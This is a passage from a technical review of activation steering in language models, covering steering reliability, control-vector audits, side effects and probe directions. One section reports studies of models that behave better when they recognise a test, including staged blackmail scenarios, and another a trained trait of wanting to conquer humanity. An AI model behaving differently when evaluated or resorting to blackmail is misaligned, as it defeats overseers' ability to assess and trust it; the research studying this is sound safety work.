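Steering results are usually averages, and the effect on individual prompts varies widely. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours and measured how each one changed the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. The average effect was positive, but on about a third of the test prompts the vector moved the logit difference the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

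A steering vector's average effect can be stable across prompts. Raj's vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the prompts used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new ones. The vectors carried over less well to a different topic. When Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, or the reverse, 9 of 16 cases had a clear effect in the intended direction.

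Two properties of the contrasting pairs predicted which behaviours Braun could steer reliably. One is the agreement in direction among the individual differences $d_i$, measured by their average cosine similarity to their mean $v$. The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along $v$, measured by the distance between their averages divided by their typical spread. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction fits the behaviour well.

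Agreement doesn't seem to cause reliability, though. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts, and adding instructions or examples made the differences agree much more. The resulting vectors were no more effective on average, and for every type of prompt, steering moved 29–43% of the test samples the wrong way. Low agreement may therefore be a symptom of how the model handles a behaviour, and better prompts can raise agreement without changing that.

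Bas and Novak found that separation between positive and negative examples did not predict steering success ($r = -0.045$). This doesn't directly contradict Braun's result, because Bas and Novak measured the size of the difference without dividing by the spread. They also used the average trait score after steering, not the change from the unsteered model, so a behaviour the model shows anyway would count as a success. But in Braun's data the raw differences also tended to be larger for the more steerable behaviours, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the disagreement.

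### What each control excludes

Researchers compare $v$ with control vectors to rule out a general disturbance as the cause of its effect, as they do in experiments that remove a direction. Each control keeps some properties of $v$ and changes others.

| Control | What it keeps | What a clear difference excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, equal length | The length of the added vector | Any push of this length would do the same |
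| Random direction, equal KL divergence | The disturbance to predictions on unrelated text | Any equally disruptive push would do the same |
| Shuffled labels | The prompts and the extraction procedure | The effect doesn't depend on which answer is which |
| Reversed sign | The line along which activations move | Pushing either way along this line does the same |

None of these controls can detect a confound that always accompanies the label. If every positive answer begins with "No", shuffling the labels removes their correlation with both sycophancy and the first word, so a vector that encodes only "No" can still outperform every control.

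Matching KL divergence is fairer than matching length because later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues derive what it holds fixed. Let $s$ be a behaviour score and $\nabla s$ its gradient with respect to the activation. Adding $c\,v$ with a small strength $c$ changes the score by

$$\Delta s \approx c\, v^\top \nabla s.$$

The KL divergence on unrelated text, $\kappa$, grows with the square of the strength,

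$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in each direction. Solving the second equation for $c$ and substituting it into the first gives

$$\Delta s \approx (\nabla s \cdot v)\,\left(\frac{2\kappa}{v^\top F v}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Once researchers fix the KL budget $\kappa$, the length of $v$ cancels out, and the result depends on how much the vector moves the behaviour relative to how much it disturbs everything else. Suppose two vectors of equal length have the same effect on the behaviour, but the second has four times the value of $v^\top F v$. At equal KL, the second is applied at half the strength and has half the effect.

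The formula holds only for small changes. Luo and colleagues found that KL grew with the square of the strength in their models, but $\Delta s / \sqrt{\kappa}$ was not constant. A result at one budget therefore allows a fair comparison between vectors but doesn't predict the effect at another budget.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered story writing with a probe's direction for events that change relationships between characters. In OLMo-3.1-32B, at the two highest strengths, positive steering raised the share of such events and negative steering lowered it. These opposite effects make a general disturbance an unlikely explanation. But they compared the vector with only one random direction, which is too few to show how often random directions would have a similar effect.

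### Two audits of the same method

Luo and colleagues compared an anti-sycophancy vector for layer 28 of Qwen3-14B with 960 controls, all matched to a KL divergence of about 0.1. The vector raised the logit difference in favour of the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on average over 128 prompts. One group of controls consisted of random combinations of the eight main directions in which the activations vary.

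| Controls (320 each) | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within main directions | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The vector clearly beat both kinds of random direction, but four shuffled vectors beat it, too many to meet the 1% significance level Luo and colleagues had set in advance. It also failed a second part of the audit, which tested whether it did better than the controls on the prompts where it worked worst. It moved the answer the wrong way by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 prompts.

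Adding the vector changed the score by 4.23, and reversing it changed the score by −3.90. A general disturbance would have pushed the score the same way for both signs. The average of the two changes is only 0.17, so nearly all of the effect depends on the sign. The random directions did have a general effect. They raised the score by 1.12 on average, and effects that depend on the sign should have averaged out because each random direction is as likely as its opposite.

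The result for shuffled labels is harder to interpret, because all four of the vectors that won had a cosine of 0.80 to 0.93 with the original. They were nearly copies of it. To see why shuffling produces such copies, let $u$ be the unit vector along $v$, and flip the sign of each $d_i$ at random before averaging. The component of the new average along $u$ has a typical size of $\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The new average as a whole has a typical length of $\mathrm{rms}\lVert d_i \rVert/\sqrt{n}$. The typical size of the cosine is the ratio of the two,

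$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}\,\lVert d_i \rVert}.$$

The $\sqrt{n}$ cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. For this vector, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. In simulations for 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the spread was never below 0.44.

In the extreme case where all the differences $d_i$ were identical, every shuffled average would be a multiple of $v$. Rescaled to the original's strength, it would equal either $v$ or $-v$, so about half of the controls would tie with the original vector, and a perfectly consistent contrast could never pass this test. More generally, Braun found that closer agreement between pairs goes with more reliable steering, but it also makes the shuffled vectors more like the original.

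One remedy is to flip exactly half of the pairs, so that whatever they all share cancels. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped half of the pairs in each block of 16. Vectors from that experiment for continuing English text in French passed the complete audit in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The audit also shows that the score depends little on the exact direction. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. These averages pool different kinds of controls, so they are only descriptive. Still, the random directions all had cosines close to zero, so outperforming them is weak evidence that $v$ is the right direction rather than one roughly aligned with it.

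Raj is more favourable and infers that the effects are specific to the learned directions, because the vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the averages for all the controls were close to zero. For shuffled labels, an average near zero is uninformative, because each shuffled vector is as likely as its opposite. A more useful measure is how often the steering vector beat nearly all of its 20 controls (their 97.5th percentile), which Raj tested at 109 combinations of model, behaviour, steering direction and strength.

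| Model | Combinations | Random, equal length | Random, equal KL | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 95.7% | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 100% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 100% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| All | 109 | 96.3% | 84.4% | 72.5% |

Shuffled labels were again the hardest control to pass, and in Llama 3.1 the steering vector passed barely half the time. Raj shuffled and rescaled the pairs the same way Luo and colleagues did, so some of these controls were probably close to the originals too.

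The two audits disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Qwen3-14B vector that failed Luo and colleagues' test beat 316 of its 320 shuffled controls (98.75%), above the 97.5th percentile that Raj required. With only 20 shuffled controls, there would have been about a 78% chance that none beat the original. Much of the difference therefore comes from the number of controls and the strictness of the threshold. In both audits, steering vectors usually did much better than random directions and only somewhat better than shuffled ones.

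### Whether behaviour identifies one direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no behavioural test can single out one steering vector. For a small strength, the logits change by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every coordinate of the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

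$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct for a single prompt, but extending it to all prompts is unjustified. Later layers are nonlinear, so $J$ varies with the prompt $x$, and $v$ and $v + v_0$ are equivalent as steering vectors only if $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$ for every $x$. If activations have two coordinates, and the output depends only on the first for one prompt and only on the second for another, then no nonzero direction leaves both outputs unchanged, even though each prompt has one that leaves its own output unchanged. Even for one prompt, such a direction may not exist, because $J$ has tens of thousands of rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and only a few thousand columns.

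Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the set of inert directions, along which later layers ignore changes, is very large, because activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably along only 57 to 139 directions in models with 4,096 and 2,048 dimensions. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts could not have revealed more than 199 directions. A direction along which activations hardly vary can also still have a strong effect when someone pushes along it, as with the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues describe. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the same as the inert ones.

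The paper's own measurements suggest that vectors perpendicular to $v$ are not inert. An inert vector would leave the logits unchanged. In one test, adding a random vector $v_\perp$, perpendicular to $v$ and of the same length, moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as they had moved when $v$ was first added to the unsteered model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding $v_\perp$ to $v$ changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing $v$ with a random vector did. Most of this difference follows from geometry. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart, so if all directions mattered equally, we would expect a factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The factors for Qwen2.5-3B were all between 0.67 and 0.73. Those for Llama-3.1-8B were lower, so that model may be less sensitive to $v_\perp$ than to $v$.

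The main evidence for equivalence comes from classifiers that scored the generated text for five traits, such as formality and politeness. The scores with $v$ and with $v + v_\perp$ usually differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. This small difference would be informative if $v$ had a large effect, but two vectors that have very little effect will also look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they give no effect size against the unsteered model.

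The steering effects may have been weak. For all ten combinations of trait and model, the mean-difference vector and the first principal component of the activations produced similar scores. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If steering had a strong and roughly linear effect, the wrong sign would have reversed it, and it would be surprising for the sign to come out right all ten times. In one case the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

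In another experiment, the difference between $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers. But noise would make a given difference look smaller, because it increases the standard deviation they divide by.

Other studies better support a weaker conclusion, that many clearly different directions can steer a model well, whether or not any two of them are exactly equivalent. Braun's seven types of prompt produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosines of 0.07 to 0.86, yet all seven types raised the average logit difference by similar amounts. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, controls with a cosine of 0.5 had most of the effect. Evidence other than good steering results is therefore needed to show that one of these directions is the model's own representation of a concept.

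### Steering a model that recognises tests

These problems matter because developers use steering in safety assessments to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, was an early case. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how the researchers steered along SAE features related to evaluation and along contrasts such as "the following is a fiction scenario" versus "a real scenario". The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test and sometimes gave more misaligned responses.

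In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) drew a causal conclusion from the same kind of experiment. Inhibiting the model's representations of being evaluated modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic inferred that, to some extent, the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than the evaluations suggest. It also offered another explanation, that considering whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse and would protect it in real use too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both explanations and says the second shouldn't be hard to test. One could, for example, apply the same vector while the model responds to realistic misuse requests that it doesn't take for tests. If it becomes more compliant there as well, the vector affects more than test awareness.

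Both readings assume that the vectors act through test awareness, and the evidence for that assumption depends on the controls. According to Smith in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the usual baseline is a random vector or one from an unrelated contrast. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's procedure on the open model GLM-5, using a staged scenario in which the model can use blackmail. One of their control vectors came from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". It changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built from the contrast between evaluation and deployment.

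The effect of the book vector also depended on its sign. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and to frequent remarks about being in an evaluation. The reversed-sign control therefore rules out general damage to the model, but an irrelevant vector can still pass it by accidentally overlapping with whatever drives the behaviour.

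Such an overlap may not need to be large. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, the steering vector had a cosine of only 0.15 with the gradient of the behaviour score, and directions constructed to have a cosine of 0.05 still had more than half of the steering vector's effect. So it would be unsurprising if vectors made from some sentence pairs about books happened to overlap enough with the directions that affect blackmail.

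The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably show real changes in behaviour under test, but wants more evidence before anyone relies on them. A single unrelated contrast can't provide that evidence. A better comparison would use many, at equal KL divergence, and report how many have as large an effect as the evaluation vector.

Researchers can also test steering on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made it act during evaluation as it would in deployment. This shows that steering can recover deployed behaviour in at least one model, but researchers had trained that model to treat the two situations differently. Nobody knows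 in advance how Claude behaves outside tests, so researchers can't run the same check on it.

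## Entanglement: why steering one concept changes others

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others too, which researchers call entanglement. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is for 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a mean-difference vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. Another language model then scored the steered texts for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Of the pairs made up of a steered behaviour and a different scored behaviour, 33% to 50% showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions, so the general disturbance from adding any vector explains little of it.

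Steering one concept can change another because the contrasting examples differ in more than the intended concept, because the two concepts' directions overlap, or because the model computes one from the other. In the last case, the side effect is a real causal consequence of the intervention, not a fault.

### Examples that differ in more than one way

A mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for honesty, but the honest examples also sound more confident. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be perpendicular unit directions for honesty and confidence. If the average activations differ by 4 along $u_1$ and by 3 along $u_2$, the steering vector is

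$$v = 4u_1 + 3u_2,$$

which has length 5. Adding $v$ raises honesty by 4 and confidence by 3. The two concepts don't overlap at all in this model, and the side effect comes entirely from the choice of examples.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues built a "medical" vector by subtracting average activations on general instructions and answers from those on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They added the vector to Qwen2.5-7B's activations while it responded to everyday instructions, and used another language model to name the main concept that steering had introduced into each response. The concepts included immune signalling, mouse models, disease mechanisms and "scientific studies". The "medical" vector therefore mixed several subjects with a way of writing about evidence.

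Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. Steering that made answers more elaborate raised several behaviours, including initiative and depth of explanation, and lowered concision. In texts written without steering, the main pattern explained only 9–10% of the variance, so the judge's scoring habits probably don't explain the result. The pattern may arise because many of the contrasting prompts differed in how elaborate an answer they called for, but the other two causes could also produce it.

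### Directions that overlap

Even with perfectly matched examples, steering one concept affects another if their directions aren't perpendicular. Take unit directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ with a cosine of 0.3. A push of 8 along the first changes the second readout by

$$w_2 \cdot (h + 8w_1) - w_2 \cdot h = 8\,(w_2 \cdot w_1) = 8 \times 0.3 = 2.4.$$

If the second readout has a standard deviation of 0.5 on ordinary text, this shift of 2.4 is 4.8 standard deviations. Steering can therefore have a very large side effect even when the cosine looks small, because the push is large compared with the second concept's natural variation.

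A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which is known as superposition, some of those concepts must overlap. But chance overlap between any two particular concepts should be small. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so the same push of 8 would move the second readout by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

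Overlap alone often fails to predict how steering one concept affects another. Since $w_1 \cdot w_2 = w_2 \cdot w_1$, the effects of steering each concept on the other should have the same sign. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18–26%. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The best of the similarity measures they tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

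This asymmetry shows that comparing two steering vectors with each other is a poor way to predict side effects. A linear explanation is still possible, because the direction that best steers a concept may differ from the direction along which later layers read it. Steering concept A could then change concept B by a different amount than steering B changes A.

### One concept computed from another

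Suppose a model uses simpler words when it infers that the user is a child. Steering its representation of the user towards "child" should then simplify its vocabulary. The same change would occur if the model made that inference from a prompt, so removing the change would make the intervention less faithful to the model's normal computation.

Perpendicular directions don't prevent this. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be perpendicular at the layer where the researcher steers, and suppose a neuron in a later MLP computes

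$$\max(0,\; w_1 \cdot h - 1)$$

and writes the result along $w_2$. If steering raises $w_1 \cdot h$ from 0 to 8, the neuron's value rises from 0 to 7, and so does the readout of the second concept after that layer. At a strength of 1, there would be no side effect at all. A test at low strength can therefore miss a side effect that appears at the strength someone actually uses.

Layer normalisation also links perpendicular directions, because it rescales the residual stream to a roughly fixed length. If the stream has length 10 and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 8, the new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 8^2}$, or 12.8. After rescaling, everything already in the stream is about 22% weaker than it would be without the added vector. Attention can cause further changes. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that steering a head's query vectors, which help determine where the head attends,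 redirects its attention. The paper attributes the accompanying loss of general ability to this redirection.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately linked unrelated behaviours. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about a fictitious character with two traits, mixed with ordinary web text, and repeated this for three characters. The model showed neither trait after this training. They then added a steering vector for the first trait and measured how often the second appeared. To test for overlap, they repeated the experiment after subtracting the second trait's direction from the vector. The table shows the highest rate they found across layers and steering strengths.

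| Trait they steered | Second trait | Original vector | Second direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking owls | Liking acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 70% | 60% |

Steering did not bring out the second trait in a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, so the training must have created the link. Removing the second direction changed the best layers and strengths but made little difference to the highest rates, so overlap between the two vectors can't fully explain the effect.

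The experiment doesn't identify the mechanism, which Hahm and colleagues leave to future work. Later layers may compute the second trait from the first, or the vector may activate a representation of the character from which the model derives both traits. Some overlap may also have remained. Braun found that quite different vectors can steer the same behaviour, so removing one may not remove everything that produces the second trait.

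### SteeringSafety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) broadly tested steering's side effects on behaviours that matter for safety. They steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods. Three start from a mean difference. CAA adds it to the activations, DIM removes the component along it, and ACE sets that component to its average on the negative examples. PCA adds the direction in which the activations vary most, and LAT adds the direction in which differences between random pairs of activations vary most.

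They targeted refusal, hallucination and bias, and tested each steered model on the other areas of an 18-dataset benchmark. These areas include reasoning, honesty about facts, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy and claiming human traits. In the standard setting, they discarded any steering vector that changed predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1.

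Let $\Delta_d$ be the change in the score on dataset $d$, and let $n$ be the number of datasets outside the targeted area. The entanglement measure is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d} \Delta_d^2}.$$

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also removes the sign that distinguishes them. Siu and colleagues therefore split $E^2$ into parts from harmful and beneficial changes. If three scores change by −6, +2 and 0 points, then $E^2 = (36 + 4 + 0)/3$, so $E$ is about 3.7 points, and harmful changes account for $36/40$, or 90%, of $E^2$.

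Across all models, methods and targets, 515 of the 990 changes were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. These counts leave out political views because neither direction counts as better. Harmful changes made up 60% of the nonzero changes but 84.3% of the squared measure, so they must also have been larger. The table shows the results for two of the targets, with entanglement in percentage points and the harmful share in brackets.

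| Area tested | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Social behaviours | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Honesty about facts | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Moral judgement | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

Steering refusal had the largest side effects overall, accounting for roughly 72% of the squared total. Excluding refusal, the harmful share would still be about 78%, based on the published breakdown.

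These figures reflect more than damage. The models already did well on some tests, such as those for bias, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. Each test of a social behaviour has about 110 prompts, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.9 points. Because the changes are squared, even random ones add to the measured entanglement. The models are also small, and they wrote at most 64 tokens per answer.

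Side effects varied between models and methods. Steering against hallucinations that contradict the given text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Llama, both PCA and CAA reduced unsupported factual claims, but PCA also reduced contradictions of the given text while CAA increased them. If reducing unsupported claims directly changed the number of contradictions, both methods should have changed it in the same direction. At least one of these side effects therefore probably depends on the particular vector or how it was applied. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause of entanglement, but they stress that their experiments don't test it.

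### What entanglement does to a causal claim

Suppose a researcher adds an honesty vector and the model admits its mistakes 12 percentage points more often. Probes show that the honesty readout rose by 8 and the confidence readout by 2.4. If the behaviour depends linearly on both, with unknown weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, then

$$8\beta_1 + 2.4\beta_2 = 12.$$

This holds whether honesty produces the whole effect ($\beta_1 = 1.5$, $\beta_2 = 0$) or confidence does ($\beta_1 = 0$, $\beta_2 = 5$). Testing more prompts makes the estimate of 12 more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither do random control vectors or equal KL divergence.

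A second vector that moves the two concepts in different proportions would help separate their effects. If it raises honesty by 8 without changing confidence, and the model still admits mistakes 12 points more often, then $\beta_1$ is 1.5 and confidence contributes nothing. This assumes that the effects are roughly linear and that the probes actually measure honesty and confidence.

If the model instead computes confidence from honesty, steering honesty can change the behaviour even if the whole effect passes through confidence. To measure how much of the effect passes through confidence, the researcher would have to steer honesty while holding confidence at its original value in the later layers, as in causal mediation analysis. Removing the confidence direction from the steering vector isn't enough, because a later layer can add it back.

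### Cleaner contrast pairs

The most direct way to fix a mixed vector is to match the examples on everything except the intended concept. For sycophancy, this would mean that sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers begin with "Yes" equally often. Quite different vectors can steer the same behaviour, so researchers could also try several contrasts and choose among the resulting vectors by their side effects.

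Matching only works for differences that someone has thought of. Some concepts are also hard to separate in natural text. For example, an honest answer to a difficult question is often less confident than a dishonest one. A set of examples that leaves out these less confident honest answers may no longer represent honesty very well.

### Projecting out other directions

A researcher who knows the direction of the unwanted concept can subtract it from the steering vector. For the two directions with a cosine of 0.3, this gives

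$$v' = w_1 - 0.3\,w_2,$$

which is perpendicular to $w_2$. The cost is small in this case, since the added vector has to be only 5% longer to move the first readout by the same 8. In general, it has to be $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long, where $c$ is the cosine. At a cosine of 0.9, that is 2.3 times as long, which makes off-distribution activations and other side effects more likely.

Projection removes the second concept from the vector whether overlap or badly matched examples put it there, so its success doesn't show which was the cause. It also protects only the concepts that the researcher projects out, and only at the layer where the vector is added. Hahm and colleagues' results show that projection can achieve little when the link between the concepts lies elsewhere.

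Other evidence is mixed. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work in which adding several steering vectors together succeeded when they were nearly perpendicular. But Ong and colleagues cite a study of personality traits in which the behaviours still interfered with each other after the researchers made the vectors perpendicular.

### Sparse autoencoder features

SAE training doesn't reward isolated effects on behaviour, so an SAE feature isn't necessarily a purer direction than a mean difference. Hiramatsu and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which steering along a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" also increased age bias.

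Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, steered four models towards simple topics such as coffee, chess and yoga. SAE features were less effective than directions from the model's unembedding matrix, probably in part because many features were mislabelled. Intervening on the activations often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. If the researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, any reconstruction error also enters the model along with the intended change.

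### Splitting a vector into parts

Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a small SAE on the differences that make up a steering vector rather than on ordinary activations. They matched each activation from the medical texts with the most similar one from the general texts and subtracted the general activation from the medical one. The SAE represented each difference as a sum of about four features from a set of 16. They used language models to describe what each feature did when used for steering and to discard irrelevant or redundant ones. This left two to four features for each model and layer. In layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, they corresponded to cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

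To test whether these parts were purer than the whole vector, the researchers computed the average similarity between the concepts that the language model named in 128 steered responses. A higher value means a more consistent effect. For comparison, they split the differences using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra method that needs no neural network.

| Model and layer | Whole vector | SAE parts | SVD parts |
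|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.396 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.452 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.325 |

Both methods produced more consistent parts than the original vector, and SVD scored higher than the SAE in three of four cases. However, some of the SVD parts had little to do with medical research, such as one for climate change. Filtering explains some of the improvement, since applying the same filter to randomly chosen differences also raised consistency, though usually by less than the SAE did.

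The method needs thousands of examples and many judgements by language models, and the researchers didn't check those judgements against human labels. The parts also depend on the number of features and on the SAE's random starting point, so there is no single correct way to split the vector. Most importantly, the medical experiments tested whether the parts had consistent and distinct effects, but not whether steering with one of them also changed unrelated behaviours.

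### Limiting and predicting side effects

When researchers can't separate two concepts, they can steer less often. Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering, which intervenes only if the prompt's activations pass a similarity test. For hallucination, this was usually the most effective setting and added little entanglement. It worked less well for bias, because the test questions resembled ordinary prompts so closely that they triggered the intervention too often. The vector is still as entangled as before on prompts that trigger it.

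They can also predict which behaviours to check. Ong and colleagues fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steering layer, along with a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour at the later layer. Their forecast for the effect of steering vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$r_j \cdot (W v_i).$$

Fitting $W$ and the probes takes fewer than 2,100 unsteered texts per model, while measuring all the side effects takes about 128,000 steered ones. For the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the method predicted the direction correctly in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, so the predictions are useful for choosing what to test first but can't replace the tests.

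## Comparing the three methods on the same concept

When studies apply two of these methods to the same concept, the results are often inconsistent, usually because the methods measure different things. This matters because researchers often combine methods, for example by fitting a probe and then steering along its direction, or by using patching to choose which layer to edit. Both practices depend on the methods giving consistent results about how a model represents a concept.

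### What a probe reads and how a signal appears

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates,

$$h = (s + n,\; n),$$

where $s$ is the concept, 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and $n$ is noise, meaning variation unrelated to the concept. If $n$ has a standard deviation of 3, the first coordinate alone is a poor probe, with an AUROC of about 0.68. The direction $w = (1, -1)$ gives

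$$w \cdot h = (s + n) - n = s,$$

which separates the reviews perfectly. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept on its own. The probe gives it a large weight only because it cancels the noise in the first.

The average activation is $(1, 0)$ for positive reviews and $(-1, 0)$ for negative ones, so the mean difference points along $(1, 0)$. Adding $a$ times this direction raises $s$ by $a$ and leaves $n$ unchanged. Adding $a$ times the probe's direction gives $(s + n + a,\; n - a)$, which is the activation for a concept value of $s + 2a$ and a noise value of $n - a$. If the model uses $n$ for something else, steering along the probe's direction will affect that too.

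Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A classifier can put a large weight on a sensor that doesn't pick up the signal at all. The weights therefore don't show where a signal comes from, which a surgeon needs to know before removing brain tissue. The filter, meaning the weights that extract a signal, can differ from the pattern, meaning the way the signal appears in the measurements. For a probe $w$, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_h w$, where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of $\Sigma_h w$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the example the score is $s$, which covaries only with the first coordinate, so the pattern points along $(1, 0)$.

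Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply this to a probe for two classes. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within each class. The linear discriminant, $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, is the best possible probe if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. The overall covariance adds the spread between the classes, $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples. Therefore

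$$\Sigma_h w = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu.$$

The bracket is just a number, so the pattern of the best probe is the mean difference.

Probes on real language models behave much the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared the three vectors for 150 logistic probes. The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99, but between the weights and the pattern it was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-7B. The weights also depended on the training questions more than the mean differences did. Each probe was trained five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The two least similar weight vectors typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the mean differences.

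### From the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this distinction affects steering. They built a family of directions that runs from the discriminant to the mean difference,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

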